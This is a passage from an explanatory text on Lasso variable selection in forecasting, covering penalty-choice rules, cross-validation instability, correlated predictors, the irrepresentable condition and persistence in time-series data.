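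The number of predictors that ordered validation selects depends partly on the length of the windows. In simple cases the best λ is proportional to 1/√n, so if the windows average half the length of the final sample, the chosen λ will be about 40% too high for the full sample and will select somewhat too few predictors. The error estimates are also noisier than with random folds, because the earliest observations are never used for testing.

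### Information criteria

An information criterion needs no held-out data. It adds a charge for each predictor to a measure of in-sample fit. For a regression with normal errors, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is

$$\mathrm{BIC}=n\ln(\mathrm{RSS}/n)+k\ln n$$

where RSS is the sum of squared residuals and k is the number of selected predictors. *New adaptive lasso approaches for variable selection in automated pharmacovigilance signal detection* describes how to use it with the Lasso, there for logistic regression. At each λ, the researcher re-estimates the selected predictors without a penalty and computes the BIC from that fit. Every λ with the same selected set then has the same BIC, so the criterion really chooses a set.

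Adding a predictor lowers the first term by roughly the square of its t-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error. BIC therefore selects a predictor if its t-statistic exceeds √(ln n), which is about 2.4 for 400 observations. A useless predictor passes that threshold by chance about 1.4% of the time. This hardly matters with five candidates, but with 95 useless ones BIC selects 1.4 of them on average. *Model Selection in High Dimensional Linear Regression using Boosting with Multiple Testing* (Kapetanios, Sarafidis and Ventouri, 2026) warns that ordinary information criteria can favour overly large models when there are many candidate models.

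Jiahua Chen and Zehua Chen proposed an extended BIC in 2008 to deal with this. It adds a charge for the number of different sets of size k that the p candidates allow:

$$\mathrm{EBIC}=\mathrm{BIC}+2\gamma\ln\binom{p}{k},\qquad 0\le\gamma\le1$$

With 400 observations, 100 candidate predictors, five already selected and γ = 1, the extended criterion adds a sixth only if its t-statistic is at least about 3.4. It is therefore much better at keeping out useless predictors, but also much more likely to miss weak but real ones.

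### Penalties derived from theory

A theory-based penalty starts from the condition for entering the selected set. A useless predictor enters when its covariance with the residual exceeds λ. If the residual were pure noise with standard deviation σ, this covariance would have a standard deviation of about σ/√n. Setting λ above the largest value that p such covariances are likely to reach keeps them all out. Giannone and colleagues use the rule

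$$\lambda=\frac{c\,\sigma}{\sqrt n}\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{\zeta}{2p}\right)$$

with c = 1.1 and ζ = 0.05, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Dividing ζ by 2p spreads a 5% chance of error over both tails of all p covariances. The factor c adds a margin.

Their industrial production data have 130 predictors and 659 months, so Φ⁻¹(1 − 0.05/260) is 3.55, 1.1/√659 is 0.043, and λ is about 0.15σ. If the predictors were uncorrelated, the Lasso would drop every one whose least-squares coefficient is smaller in absolute value than 0.15σ. That is 3.9 standard errors, compared with about two in a conventional 5% test. A predictor at the Lasso threshold would by itself explain about 2% of the variance of the outcome.

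The rule can therefore discard much predictive power when the relation is dense. Suppose 50 of the 130 predictors each have a coefficient of 0.1σ. Together they explain a third of the outcome's variance, but each has only about a 9% chance of selection, so the Lasso would keep four or five.

The rule also requires σ, which the forecaster doesn't know. Researchers can plug in the true value in simulations, but with real data they have to estimate it from residuals. The residuals depend on which predictors are selected, so Giannone and colleagues used an iterative procedure.

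Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006), in *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, avoid this by using the standard deviation of the outcome, s, in place of σ. In glmnet's scaling their penalty weight is

$$\lambda=\frac{s}{\sqrt n}\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{2p^2}\right)$$

where p now counts all the variables, including the outcome. For the industrial production data and α = 0.05 this gives 0.18s, which is stricter still, because s is larger than σ whenever the predictors help. Their aim was to map which variables in a large system are directly related, by regressing each variable on all the others. In a simulation with 1,000 variables and 600 observations, the method found 1,109 of 1,747 true links and reported only two false ones. The list was almost free of errors, but it missed more than a third of the links.

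### Why the best forecast admits useless predictors

Meinshausen and Bühlmann also proved that forecasting and selection require different penalties. In their example, one predictor is related to the outcome and all the others are noise. As the sample and the number of predictors grow, the λ with the lowest forecast error selects the wrong set with probability approaching one. It keeps many of the noise variables. Even with a fixed number of predictors, the chance of including a useless one does not fall to zero.

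A calculation with soft thresholding shows why. It assumes 400 observations, a noise variance of one and 100 uncorrelated predictors, of which five have a coefficient of 0.5 and the other 95 have no effect. Every estimate has a standard error of 0.05. The next table gives the expected results at different penalty weights λ, including the one each rule would typically choose. The Lasso almost always selects all five real predictors at every λ shown.

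| λ | Rule | Expected squared forecast error | Useless predictors selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | | 1.061 | 30 |
| 0.06 | | 1.053 | 22 |
| 0.07 | Minimum error | 1.051 | 15 |
| 0.08 | | 1.053 | 10 |
| 0.12 | BIC | 1.088 | 1.4 |
| 0.15 | One standard error | 1.125 | 0.3 |
| 0.17 | Extended BIC (γ = 1) | 1.156 | 0.07 |
| 0.19 | Theory (c = 1.1, ζ = 0.05) | 1.196 | 0.01 |

At λ = 0.07, the Lasso selects 15 useless predictors along with the five real ones. The coefficient on each useless predictor is only the amount by which its estimate happens to exceed 0.07, so all 15 together add just 0.014 to the expected squared error. Shrinking the five real coefficients by 0.07 adds more, 5 × 0.07², or about 0.025. Raising λ to 0.19 removes the useless predictors but increases the error from shrinkage to 0.18. The best forecast therefore includes many useless predictors with small coefficients.

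More data would not help, because with 1,600 observations the standard errors and the best λ both halve, and about 15 useless predictors still get in. Lasso can recover the right set only if λ falls more slowly than 1/√n as the sample grows. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that with such a λ, the chance of selecting exactly the right set approaches one very quickly, provided that the real effects are not too weak and the useless predictors are not too closely related to the real ones.

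When the effects are this strong, post-Lasso with a high λ avoids the conflict. Least squares on only the five real predictors would have an expected squared error of about 1.013, well below any error in the table.

This works less well for weaker effects. If the five real coefficients were 0.15 instead of 0.5, they would still explain about 10% of the outcome's variance. But a λ of 0.19 would keep each of them only about 20% of the time, compared with about 95% for a λ of 0.07.

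### What theory says about cross-validation

Cross-validation was the usual way to choose λ long before anyone had shown that it works well for the Lasso in general. Chetverikov, Liao and Chernozhukov (2016), in *On Cross-Validated Lasso*, filled much of that gap. For sparse relations with s real predictors and normal noise, they proved that the typical error in the fitted values is at most of the order

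$$\sqrt{\frac{s\ln p}{n}}\times\sqrt{\ln(pn)}$$

The first factor is the best rate that any method can guarantee, and the second grows very slowly. Cross-validation therefore comes close to the best possible accuracy, and the forecaster does not need to know σ. The result covers cases with far more predictors than observations, but it assumes a random sample, so it does not directly apply to time series.

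Their guarantee for the selected set is much weaker. It bounds the number of selected predictors by s times several logarithmic factors. With 400 observations and 100 candidates, those factors multiply to more than 1,000, so the bound is not useful for a sample of that size.

Chetverikov and colleagues also ran simulations with four real predictors, coefficients of 1, −1, 2 and −2, and correlation between neighbouring predictors. They used five-fold cross-validation and repeated each experiment 5,000 times. The cross-validated Lasso's error was only slightly above the lowest error achievable with any fixed λ. A theory-based λ much like the one above gave a far larger error in most cases, even though they calculated it using the true σ. But with 100 observations and 40 candidates, cross-validation usually selected between 5 and 30 predictors rather than the four real ones.

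They traced this to the size of λ. In most of their designs, the largest covariance between the noise and any predictor exceeded the cross-validated λ more than 99% of the time. The theory-based rule is designed to keep λ above that covariance. Cross-validation's low λ therefore explains both its accuracy and the large number of predictors it selects.

### Flat error curves and random folds

In the table of rules above, the expected error changes by only about 1% between λ = 0.05 and λ = 0.08, while the number of useless predictors falls from 30 to 10. When the error curve is this flat, small random differences in the data, or in how observations are assigned to folds, determine where its minimum lies.

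In *Investigating the instability of variable selection in Lasso-penalized Cox proportional hazards models*, Dobies and Huscher (2026) measured this effect in medical data on 638 people aged 70 and over, 178 of whom died or had a cardiovascular event. They ran ten-fold cross-validation 500 times on the same data, changing only the random seed that assigns people to folds. Depending on the seed, the Lasso selected from 3 to 16 of the 20 predictors.

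Accuracy hardly changed with the seed. The concordance index, roughly the share of pairs of patients that the model ranks in the right order, was 0.685 for one seed that gave 3 predictors and 0.694 for another that gave 16. One biomarker had the largest typical coefficient of the 20 predictors, but the model still excluded it with some seeds.

The problem was milder for deaths alone (882 people, 218 deaths), where the Lasso selected between 13 and 20 of the 20 predictors. For the combined outcome, using more folds reduced the standard deviation of the number selected from 5.3 with three folds to 3.7 with fifteen, but twenty folds brought no further reduction. For deaths alone, ten folds gave the steadiest results. These are survival models with few predictors, so the figures don't carry over directly to economic forecasts, but any Lasso with a flat error curve and random folds has the same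 weakness.

Roberts and Nowak (2014), in *Stabilizing the lasso against cross-validation variability*, found that the selected set of predictors can be extremely sensitive to the cross-validation folds. They proposed the percentile-lasso as a remedy. As *Review and evaluation of penalised regression methods for risk prediction* explains, the researcher repeats cross-validation with new random folds, say 50 times, and uses a high percentile of the 50 chosen values of λ instead of relying on a single run. Roberts and Nowak recommend the 95th percentile in most situations, which with 50 runs is about the third-highest λ.

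They found that this made the selected set considerably more stable and reduced selection errors. It may also improve forecasts by guarding against the occasional run that picks a very low λ. Taking a high percentile rather than the average also helps counter cross-validation's tendency to select too many predictors.

Repeating cross-validation removes only the randomness of the folds. Fixing the seed makes the result reproducible but no more reliable, since the seed is arbitrary. Leave-one-out cross-validation, in which every observation is its own fold, and validation in time order involve no random assignment. The error curve is still flat in all these cases, so a few new observations can still move its minimum and change which predictors are selected. Some methods, such as the one in Lim and Yu's *Estimation Stability with Cross Validation (ESCV)* (2013), make stability part of the criterion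 for choosing λ.

### Inflation forecasts under the two rules

Kapetanios and colleagues compared the minimum-error and one-standard-error rules in simulations and in forecasts of US inflation. Their simulations covered 108 designs with four real predictors, 100 to 300 candidates and 100 to 300 observations. The part of the outcome explained by the four predictors had three times the variance of the noise. In the median design, the Lasso selected exactly the four real predictors 37% of the time under the one-standard-error rule and 0.7% of the time under the minimum-error rule. After re-estimation by least squares, the selected coefficients were also more accurate under the one-standard-error rule.

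Inflation is much harder to predict. The researchers used 200 quarterly macroeconomic series to forecast consumer price inflation one, two and four quarters ahead. They forecast both the change in inflation in the final quarter of the horizon and the average inflation over the whole horizon minus current inflation. These are the same when the horizon is one quarter. At each of 36 successive dates, they used an expanding window to select the predictors again, re-estimate their coefficients by least squares and make new forecasts.

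They measured accuracy with the out-of-sample R², the percentage by which a method reduces the average squared error of a simple benchmark. For the change in inflation, the benchmark predicts no change. For average inflation, it predicts that inflation will stay at its current rate. A negative value means the method did worse than the benchmark.

They also tested several relatives of the Lasso. *Model Selection Techniques* (2018) explains that the adaptive Lasso and two other penalties, SCAD and MCP, are meant to correct the bias caused by shrinkage. The adaptive Lasso penalises predictors less if they had large coefficients in a first estimation, while SCAD and MCP stop increasing the penalty once a coefficient is large. The prefiltered Lasso first removes common movements from the data. Boosting with Multiple Testing (BMT), the method Kapetanios and colleagues propose, adds one predictor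 at a time, as long as the best remaining candidate passes a strict significance test. The table gives the out-of-sample R² in percent, with the average number of selected predictors in brackets.

| Method | One quarter | Change, two quarters | Change, four quarters | Average, two quarters | Average, four quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso, minimum error | 24.5 (0.94) | −67.2 (1.25) | −1.5 (0.33) | −14.1 (2.19) | −1.9 (3.53) |
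| Lasso, one standard error | −0.5 (0) | −0.2 (0) | −0.3 (0) | −0.6 (0) | −8.7 (0.11) |
| Prefiltered Lasso, minimum error | −55.3 (14.67) | −18.5 (2.61) | −0.3 (0.28) | −153.8 (7.56) | −79.0 (31.67) |
| Prefiltered Lasso, one standard error | −0.5 (0) | −0.2 (0) | −0.3 (0) | −0.6 (0) | −216.4 (14.11) |
| Adaptive Lasso, minimum error | 35.7 (1.56) | −58.3 (1.08) | −2.6 (0.33) | −14.1 (1.89) | −16.7 (3.92) |
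| Adaptive Lasso, one standard error | −0.5 (0) | −0.2 (0) | −0.3 (0) | −0.6 (0) | −2.5 (0.08) |
| MCP | 19.3 (5.86) | −3.3 (10.69) | 1.2 (0.56) | 39.9 (4.56) | 47.8 (8.06) |
| SCAD | 29.7 (9.47) | −8.4 (14.72) | −1.0 (0.17) | 12.5 (12.00) | 56.6 (10.97) |
| BMT | 38.6 (2.00) | −1.1 (1.08) | −13.7 (1.33) | 38.7 (1.06) | 41.3 (4.28) |
| Four past values of the outcome | 13.1 (4) | −1.6 (4) | −1.9 (4) | 15.7 (4) | 13.4 (4) |

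Under the one-standard-error rule, the ordinary Lasso selected no predictors at any of the 36 dates, except when forecasting average inflation over four quarters. Without predictors, its forecast was the historical mean of the outcome. At the one-quarter horizon, this lost predictive power, since the minimum-error Lasso cut the squared error by about 25% with roughly one predictor on average. At two quarters, selecting no predictors worked better, because the minimum-error Lasso did far worse than the benchmark, again with only one or two predictors.

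The minimum-error rule does not always select many predictors. When little is predictable, the cross-validated error can be lowest with few or no predictors. The danger is then that Lasso selects a wrong predictor and re-estimation gives it a large coefficient. For average inflation over four quarters, the one-standard-error Lasso selected only about four predictors in total over all 36 dates, but its R² was −8.7%, against −1.0% for the historical mean.

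With 36 forecasts, a few bad quarters can decide such comparisons, and the results also depend on what else is in the regression. In the table, only the forecasts in the last row use past inflation. On a slightly shorter estimation sample, BMT had an R² of 38.0% at one quarter. Adding the latest change in inflation to the regression raised it to 43.0%, but adding the latest two changes lowered it to −23.3%.

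The rules also selected different predictors when the researchers applied them once to the full sample of 212 quarters for the one-quarter forecast. The one-standard-error Lasso selected none. The minimum-error Lasso selected a help-wanted index and two measures of business balance sheets. BMT selected two others, the real money supply and the three-month Treasury bill rate.

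## Why correlated predictors replace one another

Two economic series, such as two measures of factory activity or two interest rates at neighbouring maturities, often carry nearly the same information about an outcome. Once the Lasso has selected one, the other explains little more. A difference too small to measure reliably can determine which one it selects, but the forecast is about equally good either way.

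### Two close substitutes

Consider two standardised predictors with a correlation of 0.9. The outcome has a variance of one, and its covariances with the two predictors are 0.50 and 0.48. The first predictor enters at λ = 0.50, and its coefficient is then 0.50 − λ. The second predictor's covariance with the residual is

$$0.48-0.9\,(0.50-\lambda)=0.03+0.9\lambda$$

This equals λ only when λ falls to 0.30, so the Lasso selects only the first predictor as λ falls from 0.50 to 0.30. If the two covariances were swapped, it would select only the second over the same range.

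With 100 independent observations, the two predictors could easily change places by chance. The gap of 0.02 is the covariance of the outcome with the difference between the predictors. That difference has a variance of 2 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2, so the standard error of the gap is about √(0.2/100), or 0.045. If 0.50 and 0.48 are the true covariances, the second predictor will come out ahead in about a third of samples. The gap would reach two standard errors only with about 2,000 observations.

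Uncorrelated predictors with such similar covariances also change places from sample to sample, but there it hardly matters, because the second follows almost at once. The higher the correlation, the longer the first predictor keeps the second out:

| Correlation between the predictors | λ at which the second enters |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 |

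If the Lasso selects the same predictors over a wide range of λ, that is no evidence that it would select them in another sample. At a correlation of 0.95, the first predictor remains the only one selected while λ falls by four-fifths, but a change of just over 0.02 in one covariance would replace it with the second.

The forecasts change much less. At λ = 0.30, whichever predictor is selected has a coefficient of 0.20, and the two possible forecasts have a correlation of 0.9. Their expected squared errors are 0.840 with the first predictor and 0.848 with the second, compared with 1 for a forecast with no predictors. Re-estimating by least squares in a large sample would lower these errors to 0.750 and 0.770. Using both predictors would give 0.745, so the second adds almost nothing to the first.

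Ridge regression treats the pair quite differently. At λ = 0.30 its coefficients are about 0.25 and 0.20, and exchanging the covariances merely exchanges these two numbers. (The elastic net adds a ridge penalty to the Lasso's partly for this reason.)

Each additional group of substitutes multiplies the number of equally good sets. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) discusses a case with two pairs of substitutes, where any set with one predictor from each pair is about as good as any other. Two pairs give four such sets, and ten pairs would give 1,024. The paper proposes reporting several sets, along with the predictors that can replace one another, instead of a single list.

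### A useless predictor that never leaves

More data would eventually show which of the two substitutes has the larger covariance. In other cases, correlation causes the Lasso to select the wrong predictors however large the sample is.

The following example has no sampling noise, so every covariance equals its true value. Two uncorrelated predictors, P and Q, each have a true coefficient of 1. A third predictor, R, has a true coefficient of zero but a correlation of *a* with each of them. P and Q each have a covariance of 1 with the outcome, while R has a covariance of 2*a* with it.

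If a = 0.6, R's covariance is 1.2, so it enters first. It is the only predictor selected until λ falls to 0.7, when P and Q enter together. Below 0.7, P and Q each have a coefficient of 1 − λ/0.7, and R has a coefficient of λ/1.4. If a = 0.4, P and Q enter first, at λ = 1, and R never enters.

| λ | P and Q, a = 0.6 | R, a = 0.6 | P and Q, a = 0.4 | R, a = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
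| 0.7 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When a = 0.6, R's coefficient reaches zero only when the penalty is also zero, so no positive λ selects the right set, {P, Q}, even with perfect data.

The Lasso can select R because it shrinks the coefficients of P and Q. Suppose it had selected only P and Q. It would have shrunk each coefficient by λ, so the residual would still contain λ(P + Q), whose covariance with R is 2aλ. R stays out only if 2aλ is no larger than λ, so a must be at most 0.5. Because λ cancels, changing the penalty cannot keep R out when a is larger. The false predictors in Su and colleagues' simulations also entered because shrinkage left some signal in the residual, but they were correlated with the real predictors only by chance in the sample, while R's correlations with P and Q are permanent.

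Whether the Lasso selects R also depends on the signs of the coefficients. If Q's coefficient were −1, the leftover would be λ(P − Q), R's covariance with it would be zero, and the Lasso would never select R, even with a = 0.6.

### The irrepresentable condition

Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, extended this calculation to any number of predictors. For each useless predictor k, regress it on all the real ones, and write θₖⱼ for the coefficient on real predictor j. The irrepresentable condition is

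$$\Big|\sum_{j}\theta_{kj}\,\mathrm{sign}(\beta_j)\Big|<1\quad\text{for every useless predictor }k$$

where the sum runs over the real predictors and βⱼ is predictor j's true coefficient in the forecast. In the example both θ's equal a, so the sum is 2a. The name reflects the requirement that the real predictors must not represent a useless one too well.

Zhao and Yu proved that if the condition holds with some margin, the probability of selecting exactly the right predictors approaches one as the sample grows, provided that λ falls to zero more slowly than 1/√n. If the sum exceeds one for some useless predictor, the probability does not approach one, even if a forecaster could pick the best λ for each sample. They proved the second result only for a fixed number of predictors. The first also holds when the number of predictors grows with the sample, and that number can grow exponentially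 if the noise is normal. Meinshausen and Bühlmann had independently found a similar condition in work on graphs.

In one of Zhao and Yu's simulations, with 1,000 observations, an irrelevant predictor had a correlation of 2/3 with each of two relevant ones. When the relevant predictors had coefficients of 2 and 3, the Lasso selected the irrelevant predictor first and never dropped it. When the coefficients were −2 and 3, the Lasso dropped it at a suitable λ.

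High correlation does not by itself break the condition. With only one real predictor, the condition holds as long as no useless predictor is perfectly correlated with it. It also holds when every pair of predictors has the same positive correlation, or when correlations decay geometrically with distance along a list, as in 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and so on. It can fail when a useless predictor is moderately correlated with several real ones at once. A composite index is an extreme case. If an index is exactly the standardised sum of P and Q, its correlation with each is 0.71 and the sum in the condition is 1.41. Because a single coefficient of 1.41 incurs a smaller penalty than two coefficients of 1, the Lasso then selects only the index, which does little harm to the forecast.

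A forecaster who doesn't know which predictors are real cannot check the condition directly, but knowing how many are real can be enough. Zhao and Yu show that the condition holds if every correlation between predictors is smaller than 1/(2q − 1) in absolute value, where q is the number of real predictors. This limit is 0.11 for five real predictors and 0.05 for ten. Few economic data sets would have correlations this low, but many with higher correlations still satisfy the condition.

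To see how often the condition holds, Zhao and Yu drew 1,000 random correlation matrices for each combination of the number of candidate predictors and the number of real ones. The correlations are like those that independent predictors would show by chance in a sample with only as many observations as predictors. The table gives the percentage of matrices that met the condition when all the real coefficients were positive.

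| Candidates | One in eight real | One in four real | Half real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100 | 72.7 | 33.8 |
| 32 | 83.1 | 22.3 | 1.3 |
| 128 | 43.0 | under 1 | 0 |
| 256 | 19.5 | 0 | 0 |

Economic correlations have more structure than this, so the percentages do not apply to economic data, but the condition becomes much harder to meet as the number of real predictors rises.

The condition also separates Lasso's successes from its failures quite sharply in finite samples. Zhao and Yu simulated data sets of 100 observations on 32 predictors, five of which affected the outcome, with very little noise. They used 100 correlation patterns, 67 of which violated the condition, and simulated 1,000 data sets for each. They then searched each data set's whole Lasso path for a model with exactly the right predictors and signs. The path nearly always contained one when the largest sum was below 0.8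 and almost never did when it was above 1.3.

Something similar can happen with real predictors. In *Stability Selection*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2009) used data on 115 bacterial samples, with vitamin B2 production as the outcome and the activity of 4,088 genes as predictors. They left six genes that were strongly related to the outcome unchanged and shuffled the values of the other 4,082 across samples, which made those genes useless as predictors. The Lasso could not select all six at any λ without also selecting many shuffled genes. The shuffled genes were correlated with the six only by chance, but chance correlations can be large with 115 samples and thousands of genes.

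*A Stable Lasso* (Nouraie, Zhu and Muller, 2025) still starts from the same problem: the Lasso may be unable to tell a useless predictor from a real one that it closely resembles, even with more data or a different penalty. The paper reviews remedies ranging from resampling to extra penalties on selecting correlated predictors together.

### Large enough coefficients, enough data

The irrepresentable condition describes selection as the sample grows without limit. In a finite sample, noise adds to a useless predictor's covariance with the residual, and the margin by which the condition holds determines how much noise there can be before that predictor enters the model.

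Suppose the outcome has a variance of one and depends on only one predictor, with a coefficient of 0.5. A second, useless predictor has a correlation of ρ with the first. At λ = 0.25, half the true coefficient, shrinkage gives the useless predictor a covariance of 0.25ρ with the residual. The Lasso selects the useless predictor if noise raises this covariance above 0.25, a margin of 0.25(1 − ρ). The noise has a standard deviation of √(0.75(1 − ρ²)/n), where n is the number of observations. The next table shows how many observations make the margin twice that standard deviation.

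| Correlation | Observations needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 144 |
| 0.9 | 912 |
| 0.99 | 9,552 |

The number of observations needed rises in proportion to (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between predictors. A correlation of 0.9 satisfies the condition, but the forecaster then needs 19 times as much data as with uncorrelated predictors. Collecting 912 quarterly observations would take 228 years.

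Real predictors must also have large enough coefficients. In the example of P, Q and R with a = 0.4, the condition holds, but if Q's coefficient is 0.1 instead of 1, the Lasso selects Q only when λ is below 0.1. The margin that keeps R out is then at most (1 − 2 × 0.4) × 0.1 = 0.02. With 100 observations and a noise variance of one, the noise in R's covariance has a standard deviation of about 0.08, so R will often enter along with Q or before it. The margin would reach twice the standard deviation only with 6,800 observations.

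In Zhao and Yu's theorem for growing numbers of predictors, this requirement is a lower limit on the size of the real coefficients. The smallest of them may shrink as the sample grows, but it must shrink more slowly than 1/√n, the rate at which sampling noise falls. The Lasso cannot reliably distinguish a coefficient below that limit from noise, but leaving out its predictor makes the forecast only slightly worse.

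### Why accurate forecasts need weaker conditions

The example with P, Q and R also shows that the forecast depends little on selecting the right set. At λ = 0.1, the Lasso selects the right set when a = 0.4, and its shrinkage adds 0.020 to the expected squared error. When a = 0.6, it also selects R, and its shrinkage adds 0.021. Both amounts are about 1% of the variance of the predictable part of the outcome, which is 2 in both cases.

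When predictors are correlated, many errors in their coefficients have little effect on the forecast. Moving a weight of δ from one predictor to another changes the forecast by δ times the difference between the predictors' values. For standardized predictors with correlation ρ, the average squared change is 2(1 − ρ)δ², which is 2δ² when they are uncorrelated but only 0.2δ² when their correlation is 0.9.

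A general guarantee of accuracy follows from the fact that the Lasso coefficients minimise the penalised objective. The true coefficients can do no better on that objective, so

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_t(\hat f_t-f_t)^2\le\frac1n\sum_t u_t(\hat f_t-f_t)+\lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|-\lambda\sum_j|\hat\beta_j|$$

where f is the forecast from the true coefficients, f̂ the Lasso's, and u the noise. If λ is at least as large as every predictor's absolute covariance with the noise, the first term on the right is at most λΣ|β̂ⱼ − βⱼ|, which is no larger than λΣ|β̂ⱼ| + λΣ|βⱼ|. The terms in β̂ then cancel, leaving

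$$\frac1n\sum_t(\hat f_t-f_t)^2\le4\lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|$$

This argument holds however strongly the predictors are correlated, even if two are identical, and however small their coefficients are. As the sample grows, λ can fall towards zero without dropping below the noise covariances, so the error in the fitted values also falls towards zero as long as the sum of the true coefficients stays bounded.

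However, the bound is usually very loose. For P and Q at λ = 0.1 it gives 0.8, about 40 times the actual error. Stronger guarantees, in which the error depends on the number of real predictors, do require limits on correlation, but these are weaker than the irrepresentable condition. Some of the extra error from correlation may also be unavoidable in practice. Zhang et al., in *Lower Bounds on the Performance of Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Sparse Linear Regression*, proved that when predictors are close to linearly dependent, methods that run in reasonable time can have a substantially larger forecast error than the best possible method. Their proof relies on a standard assumption in complexity theory.

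Accuracy also depends on whether the substitutes keep moving together. Suppose an outcome with a variance of one depends only on the first of two predictors, with a coefficient of 0.5, but the Lasso has selected the second and given it a coefficient of 0.2. If the predictors have a correlation of 0.9, the expected squared error is 0.86. If the correlation later fell to zero, the error would rise to 1.04, which is worse than using no predictor.

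### Ten Lassos on one housing survey

Mullainathan and Spiess (2017), in *Machine Learning*, tested how much the set of selected predictors varies, using data on 51,808 owner-occupied homes from the 2011 American Housing Survey. They predicted the logarithm of each home's value from 150 variables, such as floor area, number of rooms and region.

They first chose λ by estimating the Lasso on a random tenth of the homes and finding the value that best predicted the rest. Then they randomly divided all the homes into ten parts of about 5,000 and estimated the Lasso on each part with that same λ. Because λ was fixed and the division was random, any differences between the ten estimated models came from sampling variation.

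The article, in the Journal of Economic Perspectives (2017), charts the variables selected by each of ten Lassos, which were fitted to separate parts of the data. Each Lasso left out more than half of the variables, but not the same ones, and the chart shows few stable patterns. The Lassos nevertheless explained roughly the same share of variance in each part. Each part had more than 30 homes for every variable, far more data per predictor than most macroeconomic forecasters have.

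Mullainathan and Spiess attribute the instability to predictors that can substitute for one another. The number of rooms and the floor area of a house are closely related, so a Lasso can use either one to make similar predictions. An ordinary regression on both would have large standard errors, warning the researcher that the data cannot separate their effects. The Lasso sets one of the coefficients to zero without any such warning.

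In their main exercise, the Lasso estimated on 10,000 homes left out the number of dining rooms. It might well have selected that variable in another sample, so the omission doesn't show that dining rooms have no effect on prices. Although its selection was largely a matter of chance, the Lasso was slightly more accurate than least squares on all the variables, explaining 43.3% of the variance among the other 41,808 homes, against 41.7%.

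Mullainathan and Spiess regard the irrepresentable condition as unrealistic for these data. The experiment does not test the condition directly, since nobody knows which variables belong in the true model. The selected set could vary this much even if the condition held by a small margin.

### Why a sparse method cannot be "stable"

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012) proved in *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable* that no learning algorithm can be both sparse and stable. "Stable" here has a technical meaning that concerns forecast errors, not whether the list of chosen predictors changes.

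Write f̂ for the forecasts estimated from a sample of n observations, and f̂₍₋ᵢ₎ for those estimated after deleting observation i. An algorithm has a uniform stability bound εₙ if

$$\Big|\,|y-\hat f(x)|-|y-\hat f_{(-i)}(x)|\,\Big|\le\varepsilon_n$$

for every possible sample, every deleted observation and every possible new observation (x, y). Ridge regression has a bound that falls in proportion to 1/n. A bound that falls faster than 1/√n is enough to prove strong guarantees about forecast error on new data. For the Lasso, the bound can be no smaller than the largest forecast it could make from any permissible sample with half as many predictors. That number does not fall as the sample grows.

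*Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008), an earlier paper by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, gives a short proof for the Lasso using duplicated predictors. Suppose a predictor and its copy are identical in 100 observations, and the Lasso gives a coefficient of about 0.4 to whichever one it selects. In observation 101, the original is 0, the copy is 3 and the outcome is 0. With all 101 observations, the Lasso selects the original because it predicts the last outcome perfectly. Without that observation, the two predictors are tied, so the Lasso may select the copy instead, and its forecast for the deleted observation becomes 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. Adding more observations in which the two are identical would not break the tie.

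Ridge avoids this by dividing the weight between the original and the copy. One observation can shift that division only slightly, and even less in a larger sample.

The proof requires two predictors that are identical throughout the sample and then differ sharply in a single observation. Something similar might happen in forecasting when two series that have always moved together suddenly separate, but the theorem does not establish how often that happens or how much the selected set changes from one ordinary sample to another. With a few strong, nearly uncorrelated predictors, the Lasso may select the same ones almost every time.

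The theorem rules out using uniform stability to prove that the Lasso forecasts well, but other proofs are available, including one in the 2008 paper. Xu and colleagues showed there that the Lasso's forecast error converges to that of the best linear forecast if the penalty falls to zero slowly enough, given independent observations with bounded values and a fixed number of predictors. This result was already well known, and it requires neither the irrepresentable condition nor a minimum coefficient size.

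## Persistence, trends and breaks in time-series data

Most theoretical results on the Lasso assume independent observations, but in economic series each value usually depends heavily on the previous one. This persistence can make unrelated series look related, so with a penalty suited to independent data, the Lasso selects too many useless predictors. With trending series, the Lasso may instead drop predictors that forecast well only in combination. If effects change over time, the forecaster also has to decide how much weight to give old observations when selecting predictors.

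### Chance correlation between persistent series

Suppose two unrelated series each carry over a share φ of last period's value and add a fresh random shock. Tonini, Chiaromonte and Giovannelli (2024), in *ARMAr-LASSO*, show that in large samples of n periods their correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1+\phi^2}{1-\phi^2}}$$

| Share carried over (φ) | Standard deviation of the correlation, 100 periods | Independent observations with the same standard deviation |
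|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 0.11 | 83 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 47 |
| 0.9 | 0.31 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 0.44 | 5 |

At φ = 0.9, two unrelated series will show a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value about one time in ten. When a persistent series is above its average, it tends to stay there for several periods. Two such series spend long stretches on the same side of their averages or on opposite sides, and 100 periods contain too few of these stretches for them to cancel out. This happens only if both series are persistent. If their shares differ, the product of the two shares replaces φ² in the formula, and if either share is zero, the standard deviation is again 0.10.

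With 100 observations, a noise variance of one and no persistence, a useless predictor's covariance with the residual has a standard deviation of 0.1. An entry threshold of λ = 0.3 is three times that, so on average fewer than one of 100 useless predictors gets in. If the predictors and the noise both carry over 0.9 of their value from one period to the next, the same λ is only about one standard deviation, and about 33 get in. Keeping out as many useless predictors as before would take a λ of 0.93, at which the Lasso would also drop any uncorrelated real predictor with a coefficient below 0.93.

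Residuals are often persistent in practice, because overlapping outcomes share part of their errors and shrinkage leaves part of the effect of every persistent real predictor in the residuals. Chance correlations among the predictors can also violate the irrepresentable condition in the sample, even when the predictors are truly independent.
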